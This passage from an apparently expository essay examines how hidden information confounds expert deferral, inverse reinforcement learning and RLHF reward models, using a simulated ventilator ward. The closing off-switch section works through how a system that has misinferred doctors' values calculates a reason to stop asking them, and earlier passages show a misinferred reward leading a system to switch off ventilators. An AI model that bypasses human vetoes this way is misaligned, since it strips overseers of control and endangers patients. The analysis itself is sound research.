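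The researchers tested the method on invented data, on applications for home equity loans and on a large trial of stroke treatments. The facts about borrowers and patients were real, but the loan officers and doctors were simulated. Two of the three simulated decision-makers rarely used outside information and the third used it more. The method did best when the researchers assumed the right amount of confounding, but it still improved somewhat on the baseline when they assumed too much. Standard deferral improved on the baseline for the loans but not consistently across the datasets. A version of the method that also chose which person should receive each case did even better when the people differed.

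In the synthetic data, a policy designed to withstand confounding almost never outperformed people on its own, but combining it with people outperformed people alone for a range of assumptions close to the truth.

These results are encouraging, but the simulated experts used their hidden information well, and in the way the sensitivity model assumes. Another test used judgments from five real people about whether sentences were scientific. The new method performed best over a wide range of Λ, but the researchers created the confounding by deleting cases according to their outcomes. None of the tests includes an expert who noticed something real that was missing from the data.

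A router also has only the record to work from, so it has to treat patients with identical charts alike. It can learn that doctors should decide about patients with a certain chart, but it can't pick out the one who looks exhausted. In Meehl's example, a system with no record of Professor Glotz's broken leg has no basis for referring this particular Friday to a person.

Deferring is therefore worthwhile only for kinds of cases where the hidden cue is valuable enough to justify the expert's time. Gao and Yin prove that the ideal router sends a case to a person when her expected loss, including the cost of her time, is lower than the system's. In the hospital, doctors save 1.25 more lives per hundred patients than the best rule based on the chart. Most hospitals would pay for that, but a bank might not send an officer to visit every borrower for a similar improvement in its loans.

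### If experts stop looking

In Gao and Yin's model, the experts' skill is fixed. The doctors in the record examined every patient and expected to make every decision. Once a system decides most cases, doctors may spend less time at the bedside or lose practice in recognising a patient who is tiring.

A fairly small decline in the doctors' accuracy would erase their advantage in this hospital. At present, they choose correctly for 90% of the patients in each group. If that fell to 80%, the death rate would rise from 18.75% to 20%, and they would do no better than a rule that ventilates everybody. If they stopped looking at patients and ventilated half of them at random, the death rate would be 23.75%. In either case, a router trained on the old record would keep sending patients to them.

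New outcomes would eventually reveal the decline, but distinguishing a death rate of 18.75% from one of 20% would take thousands of patients. The hospital could also let doctors decide for a random share of the patients the system would normally handle. That would keep the doctors in practice and show whether they still notice things the system can't, though it would take some of the time deferral was meant to save.

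## Inferring values from people who knew more than the record shows

When a hospital leaves a decision about a patient to a doctor, it doesn't have to tell her what to aim for, but an AI system that makes the decision itself needs a goal. It can infer one from what people did, through inverse reinforcement learning. Steinhardt and Evans note in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that this method has been proposed, most notably by Stuart Russell, as a way for AI systems far more powerful than people to learn human values.

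Hidden cues threaten that proposal, for the following reasons:

1. People act on what they want and on what they know.
2. The system looks for wants that explain their actions, given only the recorded context X.
3. When a hidden cue U makes people with the same wants act differently, the system has to put the difference down to preference or to random error.
4. The system can therefore get their values wrong, and more records of the same kind won't correct it.

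### Two misreadings of the same doctors

Most methods assume that people choose noisily. A person usually takes the better option but sometimes slips, and slips less often when more is at stake:

P(a | x) = exp(β Q(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(x, b))

Q(x, a) measures how well action a serves the person's goals in situation x, and β measures how consistently she picks the better action. AI researchers call this model of choice Boltzmann rationality.

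In the hospital with a thousand identical charts, doctors ventilate nine in ten of the patients who are struggling to breathe and one in ten of the others, which comes to half of all patients. The charts don't show who is struggling, so the system has only the overall rate to go on. The formula gives one half only if both actions have the same Q, so the system infers that the doctors don't care whether a patient with this chart gets a ventilator. If it acted on that inference, it could switch off every ventilator to save electricity, and 27.5% of the patients would die.

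Suppose the system also trusts the recorded death rates, which are 28% with a ventilator and 9.5% without. It counts each death as −1 and allows for a bonus b that doctors attach to ventilation itself. The two actions are then equally good if

−0.28 + b = −0.095, so b = 0.185

The doctors now seem willing to accept 18.5 more deaths per hundred patients for the sake of ventilating. This inference is also false, and better information about the patients won't correct it. Suppose the hospital later gives the system the true death rates and a reliable note of who is struggling. Ventilating a comfortable patient adds five percentage points to the risk of death, but the system treats ventilation as a benefit worth 18.5 points, so it ventilates everybody. As a result, 20% of patients die, compared with 17.5% under a system designed only to maximize survival.

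The system could instead assume that doctors care only about survival. All 500 ventilations would then look like mistakes, judging by the recorded death rates. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Doctors always use treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B for the rest. If nobody recorded blood pressure, a standard method may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong.

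### People who know more, or less, than the model assumes

Steinhardt and Evans point out that a person may know more or less than the model assumes. If she knows more, a sensible plan can look irrational, and if she knows less, the model may conclude that she didn't want something she merely failed to get. In their example, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

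The record can therefore include information the person didn't have, as well as omit information they did have. A hospital database might include a blood test result that came back an hour after the doctor decided. A system that assumes she had seen it will misread her, just as it misreads the woman at the café.

Some behaviour doesn't fit the premise that people act on what they want and know. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who keeps forgetting passwords, and a system might infer that this person enjoys resetting them. They also simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, a model that assumed near-optimal choices assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to that. These exceptions to the premise don't make the inference more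 reliable, because they give the system more ways to be wrong.

A system can predict someone's behavior well and still be wrong about what she values. Suppose she does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something on day 100. A system that infers she enjoys boring jobs would predict 99% of her days correctly. A system that infers her actual goal but makes a few small errors about her plan could score lower.

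Economists can explain the variation without calling it preference or error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economic models of choice usually treat people as choosing the best option every time, based partly on things the analyst can't see. The value of an action is Q(x, a) + ε(a), where only the person knows ε(a). With a suitable distribution for ε, this gives the same formula as noisy choice. It is also fairer to the doctors, because it attributes the variation to private reasons instead of slips. But the standard version assumes that, once we know X and the action, the private part has no effect on what happens next. That would be true if doctors were choosing whichever antibiotic was in stock, but it is false of exhaustion, which affects who dies.

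When the assumption is roughly right, the method can work well. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Those travellers surely knew things that Google didn't, but many of their private reasons, such as stopping at a friend's house, have little to do with how good a road is for other people. Still, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that if the data omit part of people's situation, a learned reward can reflect their beliefs or constraints as well as their preferences. For example, drivers who avoid a road because they know it floods may seem to dislike the road itself.

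### How far a small error can spread

A model of human behaviour will never be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the answer depends on the model. If the system assumes that people always act optimally, any departure from that assumption can lead it to infer the wrong values. A system that uses the noisy-choice model still identifies the best actions as long as people take every action sometimes and the best action most often.

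A hidden cue can break that condition even when the experts are good. If 40% of the hospital's patients are struggling and everything else stays the same, doctors ventilate 42% of patients. For someone who has only the chart, ventilating everyone is still better than ventilating no one, because 18% of patients die instead of 23%. But the doctors don't ventilate most patients, because most don't need it, so under the noisy-choice model they appear to prefer not to ventilate patients with this chart.

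Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how large the errors in an inferred reward function can get. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same order. They prove that the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one if the system is even slightly wrong about the effects of actions, or about how much less people value later rewards than immediate ones.

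The result about the effects of actions is more relevant here, because a system that trusts recorded death rates is wrong about what ventilation does. Simple arithmetic shows why a tiny error can matter so much. Suppose a treatment has a 20% death rate, and a doctor's reward is +1 if the patient survives and −4 if he dies. Her average reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so she behaves like a doctor who places no value on either outcome. At a death rate of 28%, the average is −0.4. If both rewards were a thousand times larger, the average would still be zero at 20%, but it would be −400 at 28%. Her behaviour at one death rate can't reveal which rewards she has, so a system that uses a slightly different death rate may infer very different rewards.

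This worst case relies on rewards that few people would have. A doctor probably thinks a death is equally bad with or without a ventilator, which rules out rewards that make outcomes matter more under one treatment than the other. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the person's actual rewards have to fit the restriction.

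They also prove that small changes in observed behaviour can lead to large errors, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. In a longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), they acknowledge that the proof shows large errors only for people who are very nearly indifferent, which they expect to be rare. Hidden cues make people look indifferent more often. The doctors care a great deal about who gets a ventilator, but they look indifferent to a system that sees only the chart. If they ventilated 51% of patients rather than 49%, the system would infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate leave to future work the situations that people can only partly observe, so none of these theorems directly measures the damage from a hidden cue.

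*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the more reassuring result that the error in the learned reward stays limited if a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. This covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal or less consistent than the system assumes. It doesn't help with the identical charts, because the reward that explains the doctors' choices there is indifference, which is far from what the doctors want.

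### When people compare answers

Chatbot developers often learn what people want from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two responses they prefer, a reward model learns to score responses accordingly, and the chatbot then trains to get high scores. The usual formula is noisy choice again:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when preferences depend on something the reward model never receives, which they call hidden context. This includes hidden cues, but also who the rater was, what instructions they had, and random lapses.

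The learned scores provably rank responses by their average win rate against the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. When the formula fits the data as well as possible, each response's average predicted win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

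Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. To put invented numbers on it, suppose 80 users are well off and 20 are not, and the chatbot can give three answers:

| Answer | Value to each of the 80 | Value to each of the 20 | Average value | Average win rate |
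|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| Deadlines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The grant answer gets the lowest score even though it does the most good on average, because comparisons show which answer a student prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

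The Borda count can give the highest score to an answer that isn't the majority's first choice. Suppose 60 users rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score. If the 60 users pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Raters can therefore have a reason to misstate their preferences, as the researchers point out.

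If the hospital's doctors compared "ventilate" with "don't ventilate" for the same chart, they would choose each answer half the time. The reward model would give both answers the same score, although ventilating every patient would save 7.5 more lives per hundred than ventilating none.

### Detecting hidden context in ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects how people judge it. For a whole dataset, they calculate

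r² = (variance of the average scores) / (variance of the average scores + average variance within the ranges)

A low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation.

In a simulated test, options were numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice its number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss, so the average value was still the option's number. The Borda count, which ranks options by the share of comparisons they win, gave a different order. An option just below 0.8 won about 89% of its comparisons, while those above won only 45% to 55%. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, and the new method correctly gave wide ranges to the options above 0.8.

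The researchers then used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each group's choices separately and on both together, without indicating which instructions the raters had followed. They tested the models on pairs of responses to ordinary requests and to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

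| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response to ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the same model. Judging responses by the average of the range did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary method, so the improvement came from caution, that is, from penalising responses that some raters might strongly object to. The test measured which responses the reward models scored higher, not how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

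Mixing the two kinds of rating lowered r² to 0.53, from 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. With another way of representing the ranges, r² also fell, to 0.41 from 0.63 for helpfulness and 0.53 for harmlessness. Since 0.53 can come from either a mixed or an unmixed dataset, depending on the representation, r² is more useful for comparing datasets than as a fixed threshold. It also couldn't distinguish doctors who toss coins between the identical charts from doctors who see who is exhausted. If each option wins half the time, both groups produce the same comparisons, and two narrow ranges fit them as well as two wide ones.

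### Users who write their own prompts

In many datasets, the people who judge the responses also wrote the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that this can violate unconfoundedness. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions and like detailed technical answers. A reward model trained on such data may learn to favour technical answers to specialised questions, even when a frightened patient is asking about a rare disease.

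The researchers tested this with the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, plus artificial labels showing how each response would fare under the other criterion. When each group of simulated users wrote only its own kind of prompt, every reward model scored below 55% on prompts of the other kind, where guessing would give 50%. Mixing the prompts helped, as did a design that discourages the model from using the type of prompt to predict what the user wants. But they gave every model the criterion each user had applied, and they acknowledge that real datasets don't include this information.

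The same paper also shows how hard it is to separate two qualities that usually occur together. Its generated preferences gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. When the two qualities were unrelated in training, a reward model was right 64.5% of the time on test cases where one tended to be high and the other low. When they were strongly correlated in training, that fell to 57.8%, although accuracy on cases like those in training hardly changed (from 69.3% to 67.6%).

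*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate the features that matter to people from those that don't, and reports better results on unfamiliar data. This method should help when a model relies on irrelevant features, but it can't recover facts about the user that nobody recorded.

### What the reward leaves out

An inferred reward can also omit something that people value. The omission may not matter while people make the decisions, because they still care about what was left out. But a system that optimises the reward has no incentive to protect it. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this problem in 2020 for cases where the things people value compete for limited resources.

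Suppose nurses on a ward have 100 hours to divide between treatment (s) and comforting patients (c), and the value to patients is √s + √c. Only treatment hours are in the record, so the system's reward is √s.

| Hours of treatment | Hours of comfort | System's reward | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

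If the ward starts with too little treatment, the system improves matters at first, and a check at 50 hours would show good results. But its reward keeps rising after that, so it continues until nobody is comforting the patients, who are then worse off than when it started.

A system could even infer the opposite of what people value. If nurses spend 50 hours treating patients and 50 hours comforting them, but the record shows nothing for the hours spent comforting, a system that infers their goals may conclude that they dislike treating patients. The problem arises because comforting patients takes time away from treatment. If it didn't, leaving it out of the record would do little harm.

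### Inferring beliefs and goals together

An obvious remedy is to infer people's beliefs along with their goals, instead of assuming they knew exactly what is in the record. But different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same choices. A doctor who thinks a ventilator will cut a patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points behaves like one who expects a cut of 10 points and cares twice as much about survival. Doctors who have no goals and just follow a habit could also leave the same record.

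Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation of people's behaviour isn't enough to identify their values. As Skalse and Abate describe the result, a system that learns the goals and the model of behaviour together from one dataset, and looks for the simplest combination, will always have some degenerate solutions available.

Even perfect knowledge of people's beliefs would leave some ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem by Magnac and Thesmar from 2002, which applies however rich the data are. For any function Φ of the person's situation s, with β now standing for how much she values the next step relative to this one, the rewards

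r(s, a) and r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′) | s, a]

produce the same behaviour. This makes no difference while actions have the same effects as before, but the two rewards can recommend different things if those effects change.

One reply is to assume openly that the experts were close to optimal, as Benac and colleagues do. They ask how little missing information would make the experts' actions look close to optimal. Their method first finds the reward that best explains everyone's actions from the record alone. It then keeps that reward fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments for individual patients that explain the remaining actions.

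In simulated navigation tasks, the total adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact guided the expert and 2.7 when two did. For real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care, the adjustment was 13.7 when the method received only the time, 13.6 when it also received uninformative measurements, and 5.6 when it received everything on record. The adjustment therefore seems to track how much relevant information is missing.

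With the full record, the adjustments raised the share of matching actions from 63% to 89%. This gain is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because each patient's adjustment is fitted to the same actions it is scored on. The method also can't test its assumption that doctors who treat similar patients differently have a reason. If a careless doctor does so for no reason, the method will still attribute her choices to hidden knowledge.

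Another reply is to watch people in situations where we already know what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that estimated people's driving skill by assuming they wanted to avoid obstacles. It proposes using such examples to learn directly how behaviour reflects goals. The approach relies on people behaving similarly and having similar information when their goals are unknown.

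Comparing behaviour across several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. In the hospital, a trial would show that the doctors are not indifferent. It would establish that no rule based on the chart gets the death rate below 20%. Only 18.75% of patients die under the doctors' care, so the doctors must be using information missing from the chart to save lives.

Even when beliefs can't be identified exactly, it may be possible to narrow them down. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, do this for AI systems. They assume that the system's goal is known and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its usual environment. Even so, observers often can't tell what it will do elsewhere. In their example, a medical AI must choose a treatment for patients who also take a new drug that fixes their blood pressure. Its past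 behaviour excludes the most extreme possibilities but doesn't rule out either treatment. People are harder to predict because their goals are usually uncertain too.

### Asking for reasons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their preferences. In the hospital, the explanation "he was tiring" would move exhaustion into the record. The system could then fit the doctors' choices separately for each group, with a weight w on deaths and a cost c for ventilation itself. The odds of 9 to 1 give

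0.20w − c = ln 9 and −0.05w − c = −ln 9

so w is about 17.6 and c about 1.3. The doctors now clearly care about survival. But they also seem to dislike ventilation as much as they would dislike a 7.5-point rise in the risk of death, since c/w = 0.075.

The doctors may really dislike using ventilators, because ventilation can leave people weak for weeks. Or they may have no such dislike and misjudge one patient in ten in each group. Under the noisy-choice formula, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The stakes are four times as high for the struggling patients, so equal error rates fit the formula only if a dislike of ventilators is added to make the stakes equal. Asking doctors "Would you have ventilated him if you had known he was comfortable?" could distinguish the two explanations, if they can answer accurately.

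### Keeping the person in the decision

A system that is unsure what people want could let them overrule it. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, shows when it has an incentive to do so. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Here U is the value of the action to the person, not the hidden cue. If she always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the most the robot can expect from deciding alone.

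Suppose the system proposes ventilation for everybody with the identical chart. For half of them this saves 20 lives per hundred, and for the other half it costs five. These are the lives saved per hundred patients, compared with ventilating nobody:

| What the system does | Lives saved per hundred |
|---|---|
| Ventilates everybody without asking | 7.5 |
| Waits for a doctor who is always right | 10 |
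| Waits for a doctor who is right 90% of the time | 8.75 |
| Waits for a doctor who is right 80% of the time | 7.5 |

The doctor reviews every proposal, so the system, unlike a router that learns when to defer, doesn't need to identify the exhausted patient. Her decision is useful because it depends on something the system can't observe.

A system will value the doctor's veto only if it has interpreted her earlier decisions correctly. If it inferred from them that doctors are indifferent, it expects to gain nothing by waiting for her. If it inferred that doctors attach a bonus of 18.5 points to ventilation, it will count every ventilation as a benefit, even for comfortable patients, and every veto as a mistake. It will then calculate that ventilating everybody is worth 26 points per patient and waiting for the doctor only 18, so it has a reason to stop asking her.
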